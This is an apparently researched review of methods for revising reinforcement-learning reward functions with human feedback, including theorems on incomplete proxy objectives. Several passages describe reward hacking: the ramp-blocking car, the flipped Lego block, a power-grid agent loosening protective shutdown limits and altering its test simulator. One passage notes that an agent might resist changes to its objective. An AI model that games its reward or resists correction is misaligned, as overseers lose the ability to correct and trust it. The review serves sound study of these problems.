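# Updating AI objectives with human feedback: methods and evidence for ongoing reward design

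## What a reward function is and how people can revise it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that the scores rise. The scoring rule is the reward function. People have to supply this rule, and they often get it wrong at first or discover what they want only after watching the agent. Researchers have therefore developed many methods for changing an agent's objective after training has begun. It is less settled how much these methods help and whether careful work beforehand could replace them.

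In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to drive some of the cars on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. The goal was a short average commute, but the researchers deliberately rewarded a similar-sounding measure, average speed. Some agents stopped their car on the ramp and never merged. Suppose nine cars travel the highway at 30 metres per second while a tenth waits on the ramp. The average speed is 27. If the tenth car merges and everyone slows to 25, the average drops to 25. Blocking the ramp therefore earns more reward, but as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out, the commute of anyone stuck there grows without end.

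The usual remedy is to look at the result, edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) suspect in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that this can work in the end but is slow, ad hoc and dependent on skills that many experts in traffic or medicine lack. An edit can also create a new loophole. For instance, a penalty for stationary cars would still let the agent creep along the ramp at walking pace.

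### Basic terms

At each moment the agent's surroundings are in some state, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the agent takes an action, such as braking. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run.

The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. Later steps usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

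R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected return.

The true objective is what the people concerned want, which may be unwritten or still unsettled. The proxy reward is the function given to the agent in its place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy misspecified when the best policy under the proxy earns a lower true return than the best policy under the true reward. This definition concerns behaviour, so a proxy may contain many wrong values and still do no harm. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy in a way that fails the true objective, as the parked car does.

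In a real application, someone has to write the reward function. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research instead presents results on standard benchmarks, which come with one already written.

### The forms of human input

Judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Anyone watching can see the failure at once, but a correct reward has to specify that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

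Instead of writing the whole condition, people can react to behaviour and let a program work out the reward. The program is often a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements and serves as the reward. People can give several kinds of feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on human feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and remarked that comparing two outputs has become so common that many people treat it as the only kind.

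| Form of input | What the person does | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two trajectories | Raises the estimated return of one relative to the other |
| Rating | Gives a trajectory a score, say from 1 to 10 | Pulls the estimated return towards that score |
| Correction | Amends what the agent did | Ranks the amended trajectory above the original |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | Ranks the performance above the alternatives open to the person |
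| Choice among reward functions | Writes, edits or selects reward code | Replaces the reward, or serves as evidence about the true objective |
| Free text | Describes what is wanted or what went wrong | Favours trajectories that fit the words, or guides a rewrite of the code |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme covers nearly all of these kinds of feedback. It treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, then works out which trajectory each option stands for. In a comparison the set is explicit, since the person sees both trajectories, while in a demonstration it is implicit and includes everything the person could have done. A choice from a larger set gives more information. In their example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it. Comparing a path over the rug with a path around it reveals something about the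 rug but nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration also reveals that the goal matters, because the person could have taken a path that never reached it. However, the program can't observe an implicit set, so it has to assume what the alternatives were, and if it assumes the wrong ones, it draws the wrong conclusion.

A program can interpret free text better by considering what else the person might have said. For example, a robot that stays still forever would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water." The program can rule out that interpretation because a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. Similarly, because people tend to reward an agent for doing better than they expected, Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as "worse than the trajectory I had in mind" instead of as a fixed score of −1. Switching the robot off can also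 be interpreted as a preference for stopping over whatever the robot was about to do.

In practice, the conversion can be crude. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six types of simulated feedback. For ratings, they minimised the squared error between the predicted total reward and the score. They turned demonstrations into comparisons by pairing each one with a trajectory of random behaviour and marking the demonstration as better. In their experiments, this worked better than pairing demonstrations with other mediocre behaviour.

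### The Bradley–Terry model

Many of these forms come down to a statement that one trajectory is better than another. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects such statements to returns. It gives the chance that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as the logistic function of the difference in return:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two options have equal returns, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's return is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Under this model, people sometimes choose the option with the lower return, and they do so more often when the returns are close.

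Many authors multiply the difference in returns by a rationality coefficient β. At β = 0 the person answers at random. At β = 0.5 a difference of 3 leads the person to choose the option with the higher return only 82% of the time, and as β grows the person almost never errs. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, because doubling one has the same effect as doubling the other. They also cannot fix an absolute level, because adding 10 to both returns leaves every probability unchanged. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same family of formulas to demonstrations and corrections as well as comparisons.

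A program fits a reward model by adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. If the model scores A 3 points higher than B, the penalty is about 0.05 when the person picks A and about 3.05 when they pick B. Answers with a low predicted probability therefore change the model most.

The formula can also update a belief about which objective is right. In the traffic case, the two candidates might be "short commutes" and "high average speed", each starting with a probability of 50%. Suppose a trajectory in which the car merges scores 3 higher than the blocked ramp under the first candidate and 1 lower under the second. The probability that a person says they prefer merging is then 95% under "short commutes" and 27% under "high average speed". If the person gives that answer, the probability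 of "short commutes" rises to 78%, and a second, independent answer of the same kind raises it to 93%.

This assumes that people compare returns, but they may not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that, when people see short clips, their choices fit regret better than return. Regret measures how far each action fell short of the best one available. For example, a driver stuck in an unavoidable jam collects little reward but makes no mistake. If a viewer approves of that driver, a program designed to treat approval as a judgement of return will misinterpret it.

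### When people revise an objective, and why

People can revise the reward model while the policy is still learning. In this online setting, which *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes, they periodically label some of the agent's recent trajectories, so their judgements concern what the current policy does. By contrast, people supply offline data once, before training, so it may contain no blocked ramps if no agent had yet discovered the trick.

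Revising the reward between training runs is the older practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a repeated cycle of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward. Language models now do much of the reward writing. In one round on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. The method kept the best function and gave the model feedback for a rewrite. Each cycle needs a measure of success separate from the reward being revised. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) calls this measure the fitness function and notes that consulting it during the search may require too many resources when it relies on expert judgement.

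After deployment, revising a reward function involves people who had no part in the original design. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a hypothetical highway controller whose operators keep a changelog of problems, including complaints from the people affected and the need for new oversight measures. In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) identifies a role for people in every phase of a project, from choosing the problem to maintaining the finished system.

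One reason to revise a reward function is that the designer made a mistake. Pan and colleagues sort these mistakes into three kinds. The designer may include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, for example by giving too little weight to fuel-wasting acceleration. The reward function may measure the wrong quantity, such as speed instead of commuting time. Or it may measure the right quantity in too few places. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

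Sometimes the designer had not yet decided what they wanted. Few people know how much they would pay in tolls to save a minute until someone asks. Even what counts as doing a task properly can be vague. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports ratings of the same robot behaviour by two of its authors. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are very few, but one would expect this gap if "naturally" had no agreed meaning.

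And sometimes the designer's wishes changed. Taylor raises the case of a company whose needs shift while its system is running.

How old feedback should be treated depends on why the reward function is being revised. If the designer made an error, earlier judgements remain good evidence because what the person wants hasn't changed. If the person changed their mind, those judgements are evidence of what they used to want, and combining them with new ones will mislead. If the designer was undecided, the earlier answers may not have reflected any settled preference. When wishes change, the cause also matters, because a deployed system might nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, as Krakovna and colleagues warn.

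### Ongoing revision or a settled objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, argue that people should treat reward design as "an interactive and dynamic process". They base this on a mathematical model that compares a fixed, incomplete proxy with one that a person updates at intervals. Jeon and colleagues likewise hold that agents cannot rely on a reward "specified once and set in stone". But they warn that adapting to users takes control away from designers, which may suit a home robot and be a poor idea for a self-driving car. They also warn that if the program's model of human behaviour is wrong, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

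The alternative is to design the reward function carefully before training. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for this. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". Next, the designer picks measurable variables, such as trip duration in seconds. Finally, the designer answers "would you rather" questions about invented trajectories, and each answer rules out a large part of the remaining range of possible weights. The procedure involves a lot of interaction, but all of it can happen before the agent acts.

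Asking why average speed matters might well have caught the traffic error in advance, but it seems less likely that anyone would have foreseen the flipped block. Whether ongoing revision is worth the effort depends partly on how many failures are hard to foresee. A fair test would give ongoing revision and upfront questioning the same amount of human effort.

No single kind of evidence about revising reward functions is conclusive. A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they hold in practice. Experiments with simulated teachers, which are programs that answer in place of people, allow exact measurement because the experimenters know the true reward. But that reward normally stays fixed, so these experiments mostly test cases where the designer made a mistake, and seldom cases where people are undecided or change their minds. Simulated teachers can also answer more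 conveniently than people would. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, generated their preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model itself because collecting enough expert judgements would have cost too much. Experiments on language models often use real human judgements, but have no known true objective to check the results against. Studies of people can reveal fatigue, inconsistency and second thoughts, though they usually involve small groups and short tasks. Deployed systems involve real stakes and real changes of mind, but their operators rarely run the rejected version for comparison.

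## Theorems on what a fixed, incomplete objective costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue for ongoing revision of an AI's objective, using a model in which a person can never write down everything they care about. They show how much harm an agent can do by pursuing only what the person wrote down, and under what conditions updating the objective along the way prevents that harm.

### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. In a system that recommends videos, the attributes might include advertising revenue and the diversity of what people watch. The true objective is the person's true utility U(s), which measures how much they value the state. U is continuous, and more of any attribute always raises it.

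The attributes draw on limited resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

The person gives an agent (the paper calls it a robot) a proxy utility Ũ that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes. From some initial state, the robot changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. Eventually it brings the proxy to its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum. The model assumes nothing else about the robot's route.

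### Where the omitted attributes end up

Theorem 1 concerns the case where the state settles at some point s*. Every attribute k that the proxy omits then ends at its floor:

s*ₖ = bₖ

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has finished optimizing and an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Because C rises with every attribute, lowering this one slightly would free resources that the robot could use to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, which does not depend on the omitted attribute. So the robot has not finished optimizing, which contradicts the assumption.

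A floor may be perfectly comfortable, so Theorem 1 does not show that the person ends up worse off. Theorem 2 gives the condition for that. For any utility level u, take the set of feasible states that the person values at u or more:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

If this set is compact for every u, then for any u, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute, optimizing the proxy is guaranteed to eventually bring the true utility down to u or below, provided the lower bound on that attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails.

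A compact set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Here, that means changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Two examples, which are not in the paper, show why this matters. Let the attributes be x and y, with x + y ≤ 0, and let the proxy be x alone. If U = x + y, the robot can move units from y to x forever without changing the person's utility. The feasible states with utility of at least −1 form an endless strip, so the set is not compact. Now let U = −e^−x − e^−y, so that each extra unit of x adds less utility than the last and each lost unit of y removes more. At (0, 0) the utility is −2. If y cannot fall below −5, the robot ends at (5, −5), where the utility is about −148. If the limit is −10, the utility falls to about −22,000.

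The paper also gives a condition that is easier to check, based on each attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of resources on that attribute. The set is compact if U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero; and if ∂C/∂sᵢ stays above some positive constant. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, so the theorem is more worrying than its abstract form suggests.

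### A recommendation system in numbers

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is their sum. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. In the paper's plot, the true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began.

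Exact figures require two assumptions that the paper does not make: no attribute can fall below zero, and the path is symmetric, meaning that revenue and quality rise together while diversity and well-being fall together. Let the system start at (1, 1, 7, 7), with the attributes in the order above.

| State | Proxy (revenue + quality) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 |
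| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot passes through the best possible state, (5, 5, 5, 5), and keeps going. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum, and the person's true utility has fallen back to its starting level. Gaining the last 1% of the proxy lowers true utility by almost two more units.

With these numbers, a proxy made of any two attributes ends at 14.1. A proxy that includes three of the four ends at 17.3, which is better than the starting point even though the omitted attribute has dropped to zero. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when the floor is low enough, and zero is not low enough for a proxy with three attributes. The theorem does not establish how low omitted attributes can fall in practice, which is an empirical question.

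The early gains also suggest why people may trust a flawed objective. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis that restates and extends the model, notes that optimization tends to work well in the short term. People design an objective for conditions close to current ones, and it fails only once the world has changed enough.

### Holding the omitted attributes still

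In their analysis of the remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the compactness condition and also assume that U is concave, C is convex, and both are twice continuously differentiable.

The simplest remedy is to instruct the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its initial value, which is the only purpose for which its instructions may refer to the full state. The proxy is the true utility function with the omitted attributes set to their initial values. It therefore equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach under this constraint, so any increase in the proxy also increases the true utility.

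This low-impact rule can also prevent all improvement. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units. Revenue and quality are already as high as the remaining 2 allow, so utility stays at 16.

Keeping things constant may even be harmful. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. The robot would have to cut the tree repeatedly to hold its height constant. The reviewer concluded that the remedy suits only a static world where only the robot causes change.

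### Updating the proxy

In the other main remedy, the person looks at the state at regular intervals of length δ and each time keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. Hadfield-Menell calls this a dynamic incentive protocol.

Without further conditions, periodic checks don't guarantee that the person benefits. Between two checks, the robot could greatly reduce an attribute that the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain in the proxy. The best result the person can guarantee is no change, by switching the robot off immediately.

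The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which changes the world no more than its proxy gain requires. Specifically, no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy as the one the robot reaches while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. The robot can still take resources from diversity, but only to use them for revenue or quality.

Theorem 3 gives a rule for which attributes the person should include. They pick the J attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, whose sensitivities must be strictly higher than those of the rest. The proxy is again the true utility with current values filled in for the omitted attributes, although the robot may now change those attributes. In some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy also raises the true utility. If the robot's speed stays below ε, and every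 state within a distance of εδ lies in that neighbourhood, the person gains throughout the interval. They can repeat this until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and quality are the right choice. Suppose revenue and quality each rise by 1 between checks. The person sees utility rise from 16 to 17.6, 18.8, 19.7 and 20. When utility reaches 20, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the person switches the robot off.

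A faster robot removes the benefit. If revenue and quality reach 7 before the person's first check, utility is back at 16. If the robot finishes optimizing before that check, utility is 14.1. Diversity and well-being are now the most sensitive attributes, so the person puts those in the proxy instead. The robot passes through (5, 5, 5, 5) again and finishes at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), where utility is again 14.1, as it is at every later update. The person is following the remedy by revising the objective in response to what the robot does, but is still worse off than if they had never switched it on.

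Combining both remedies solves the problem of pace. In each round, the person includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this converges to the best feasible state. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the first proxy could be revenue plus diversity, which leads to (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. The second would be quality plus well-being, which leads to (5, 5, 5, 5) and a utility of 20. Pace matters only when the robot can change attributes the proxy omits, so here the robot can finish each round before the person looks. But holding every other attribute fixed is hard when nobody has a full list of them.

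### What the person has to know

These guarantees assume that the person can judge the current state. That is doubtful in the example, where designers omit well-being because they can hardly measure it. To know when to add it to the proxy, they would have to notice that it had become scarce. Even late information reduces the gain. Suppose again that revenue and quality rise by 1 between checks, but the person's information is one interval old. They stop the robot at (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), with a utility of 19.5. If their information is two intervals old, they stop it at (7, 7, 1, 1), and the whole gain is lost.

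The person must also know their own utility function. The reviewer who raised the growing tree objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires both U and C, and that someone who knew U could give it to the robot. One possible reply is that people can often tell what matters most now without being able to list everything that might ever matter. That is plausible, but the theorem does not cover it, because its proxy is built from U. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function.

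The person's utility function U is fixed in the model, so by watching the robot they learn only about the state of the world, not about what they want. The model therefore cannot represent someone who is undecided or who changes their mind. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and disagreements between people to future work.

Finally, the analysis assumes that the person can stop the system and change its incentives at will, as Hadfield-Menell acknowledges. An agent able to resist or steer those changes could take that ability away.

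The other NeurIPS reviewers accepted the proofs but questioned how much they establish. One thought the results depended heavily on the assumption that more of everything is always better. In that reviewer's paraphrase, Theorem 3 shows little more than that a small step uphill leads uphill. Another pointed out that engineers already build systems for specific tasks and test the objective as they go, and doubted that a fixed list of numbers could capture human preferences.

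The paper shows that interaction is sufficient under its assumptions but does not show that it is necessary, which is the most important objection for the choice between ongoing revision and careful preparation. The published abstract claims only that some interactivity is "desirable". In the example, someone who knew enough to carry out the updating remedy could have put all four attributes in the proxy at the start, or told the robot in advance to stop at (5, 5, 5, 5). Because the model rules out a complete proxy by assuming that J is less than L, it offers no evidence on whether careful preparation could produce one.

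### Incomplete contracts

Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment. A contract can't cover every situation, and some parts of a job are much easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell draws on two classic analyses. Holmström and Milgrom explain that a school might pay teachers a fixed salary because a bonus for test scores would draw effort away from teaching creative problem-solving. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need.

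In both cases the employer may do better by weakening the reward for what they can measure. Hadfield-Menell applies this to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed could outweigh less reliable rewards for driving defensively. Unlike revision, this remedy lets the employer choose a weak incentive once and leave it alone. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory to AI, and describes the structure of the performance measure there as unusually transparent.

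Hadfield-Menell compares dynamic incentive protocols, which revise the objective, to the way courts and social norms supply terms missing from a contract.

Supplying missing terms means adding new considerations as well as adjusting the weights of old ones. In a simulation in the thesis, a robot receives orders from an imperfect person, infers what the person wants and overrides orders that seem mistaken. When its model of the person's preferences includes irrelevant features, the robot learns more slowly, but the resulting loss disappears by the hundredth step. When the model lacks relevant features, the robot never recovers and keeps overriding orders it should follow, because more feedback doesn't help an agent that can't represent what the feedback is about.

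### Later results on fixed objectives

A proxy that includes every attribute can still be unsafe if its weights are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They respond to Neth (2026), who, by their account, found the original model insightful but criticized it in *Against Proxy Optimization* for considering too narrow a range of proxies. Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible states are bounded, some proxy that includes every attribute can drive true utility down to a given level if and only if a state on the frontier has true utility that low.

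In the recommendation example with a floor of zero, the worst state on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A proxy that gives revenue ten times the weight of each other attribute leads to a utility of 12.8, which is lower than the 14.1 reached by leaving two attributes out. Giving revenue only twice the weight leads to 18.9, so a moderate error does little damage in this case. Cross and colleagues prove that disastrous proxies exist but say they have not shown how likely one is to arise.

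In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much information a fixed objective would need to be safe. They consider a very capable agent whose reward depends only on outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, set no higher than what an agent with no knowledge of the world or the person's wishes would achieve. Such an agent is useless but fairly harmless. In their example, software that manages a power grid earns reward for reducing outages. A clumsy agent would do little damage, but a highly competent one might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator that tests its code.

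They prove that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the typical result of optimizing an arbitrary reward. A small p makes the bound large because any particular outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to cover very many alternatives.

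Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but this depends heavily on D. If the threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary reward gives about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Their far larger estimate holds only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among possible outcomes. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. An extension allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would probably remain very large.

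They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, weakly optimizing even a proxy with very little information can improve on them. Stopping the recommendation system at (5, 5, 5, 5) is a similar case. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better than any objective specified in advance, but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe.

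Apart from Goldilocks' Law, these results concern agents that optimize very thoroughly, but training often stops much sooner. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. It proves that if the initial policy rarely produces an output, a wrong reward for that output has a negligible effect on the result of training. Some loopholes may therefore go unused for a whole training run, and people might do best to look first for reward errors on behavior close to what the agent already does.

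Feedback can introduce errors that more feedback of the same kind will not remove. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse an agent that moves between three states. It waits in an ordinary state with no reward, passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and returns to waiting. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the proxy mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward of 2, completing the cycle earns 1 per step on the proxy, while staying on the stepping stone earns 2. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible.

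Learning from comparisons can produce this mistake. People comparing short clips may favour the one that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, but the usual formula attributes their choice to rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way and the comparisons link all the states, unlimited data produces a reward model that counts expected future reward as reward itself. In the three-state example, training on that model leads to the worst result whenever the goal's reward is large enough. The proof does not depend on when people make the comparisons, so collecting them during training would not help unless the method of interpreting them also changed.

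Someone watching the agent would see it stuck on the stepping stone and could correct the reward by hand. Marklund and colleagues doubt that such repairs are enough. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps coaching a patient through one-minute abstentions and never builds up to longer ones. Its provider could fix that, but the system might then pursue some other intermediate step.

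Repeated checks can also mislead if each one is too short. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a loop that replaces the agent but leaves the objective unchanged. A program's true score is the number of inputs on which it eventually gives the desired output, but the test runs the program for only a fixed time on each input. The paper constructs a series of replacements that each raise the timed score, and so pass the test, but lower the true score. Over the series, the timed score rises from 0 to k and the true score falls from 2k to k. The updating remedy avoids this because it assumes the person sees the true state at every check. For cases where they can't, the paper proposes using the quick test in most rounds and a longer one occasionally.

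## Formal models that treat a designer's choices as evidence

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updating remedy requires someone who knows which attributes currently matter most. Few people know their own utility function that well, but most can answer a question, pick one of two options or write a first draft of a reward. Several formal models treat each of these acts as evidence about an objective that the program cannot observe, and some also calculate which question to ask next.

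### What a question is worth

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by choosing questions to ask them. It comes from decision analysis, where the aim is usually to reach a good decision without making the person state everything they value.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a program that buys flights. A simplified version, with probabilities not in the paper, shows how to calculate the value of a question. The program asks the buyer to choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime flight. Both have one stop, so any dislike of stops doesn't affect the choice. The program considers two hypotheses equally likely: the buyer doesn't mind overnight flights, or would pay $3 to avoid one.

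| | Minds by $0 | Minds by $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the overnight flight | −6 | −9 |
| Value of the daytime flight | −8 | −8 |
| Chance of choosing the daytime flight | 12% | 73% |

The bottom row comes from the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality coefficient of 1. If the buyer chooses the daytime flight, the probability of the $3 hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12), or 86%. If they choose the overnight flight, it falls to 23%.

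Before asking, the program can work out how much it should expect to learn. The usual measure is expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The program assigns the daytime flight a probability of 43%, which gives an entropy of 0.98 bits. Some of that entropy would remain even if the right hypothesis were known, because people don't always choose the option they value more. The remaining entropy is 0.53 bits under the $0 hypothesis and 0.84 under the $3 hypothesis, an average of 0.68. The answer to the question is therefore expected to provide about 0.30 bits of information about which hypothesis is right.

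Information gain measures how much is learned about the objective, whether or not that knowledge would change a decision, while minimax regret focuses on the decision. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied minimax regret to reward functions. A policy's regret under a given reward function is the difference between the best policy's value and its own. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it has under any reward function that fits the answers so far. The program picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

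Suppose the program's only information is that the buyer would pay between $0 and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Buying the overnight flight loses at most $1 of value, and buying the daytime flight loses at most $2, so the program buys the overnight flight. It could first show the buyer the question, "Would you pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight?" Either answer reduces the maximum regret to zero, although the exact amount remains unknown.

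Regan and Boutilier's program asks whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least b. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but an analyst can turn the question into a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. The program favors state-action pairs with a wide gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. It gives more weight to gaps at pairs often visited by the current policy or by the rival policy responsible for the maximum regret. It then sets b halfway across the gap.

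They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards and a simulated teacher that always answered correctly. On average, the program found a policy with zero regret in fewer than 100 questions. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50, but needed more to prove that the policy was near-optimal. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still added up to 68% of their original total. A rule that always halved the widest range cut this total to 16%, but reduced regret more slowly.

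In another test, Regan and Boutilier's program allocated computing resources to two servers. It asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action before regret came close to zero. These results suggest that a complete reward function is often unnecessary. But the method relies on accurate answers, since one mistake can permanently rule out the true reward. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work. They also acknowledged that people may confuse the immediate reward of a state with the value of what it leads to. This confusion underlies Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone result, and asking about the reward of single actions does not prevent it.

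### A reward function as evidence

A reward function is evidence about what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) work out what that evidence is. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value. A robot that optimizes the function as written may later drive into lava.

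Inverse reward design infers the true objective from the proxy reward and the environment that the designer had in mind. It reverses the reward design problem, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* traces to work from 2009 on choosing a reward that makes an agent useful by the designer's own measure. The likelihood of a proxy is:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ lists the weights in the proxy, w\* lists the weights in the true objective, and M is the training environment. The features φ(ξ) describe a trajectory ξ, for example by counting the grass cells it crosses. The expectation E is over the trajectories that an agent optimizing the proxy would follow in M. Under this model, a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that scores well on the true objective in the training environment. Bayes' rule then turns this likelihood into a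 probability for each possible true objective.

The rationality parameter β represents the designer's reliability. If one proxy leads to a true return 2 points higher than another, the designer is 2.7 times as likely to write the better proxy when β is 0.5 and 7.4 times as likely when β is 1. At β = 0, the proxy provides no evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximation that makes β easier to interpret. The robot computes how it would behave under the proxy in the training environment, then reasons as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

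Alice's training environment contains no lava, so every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. The proxy's weight on lava therefore gives no evidence about lava, so the robot's belief about it does not change.

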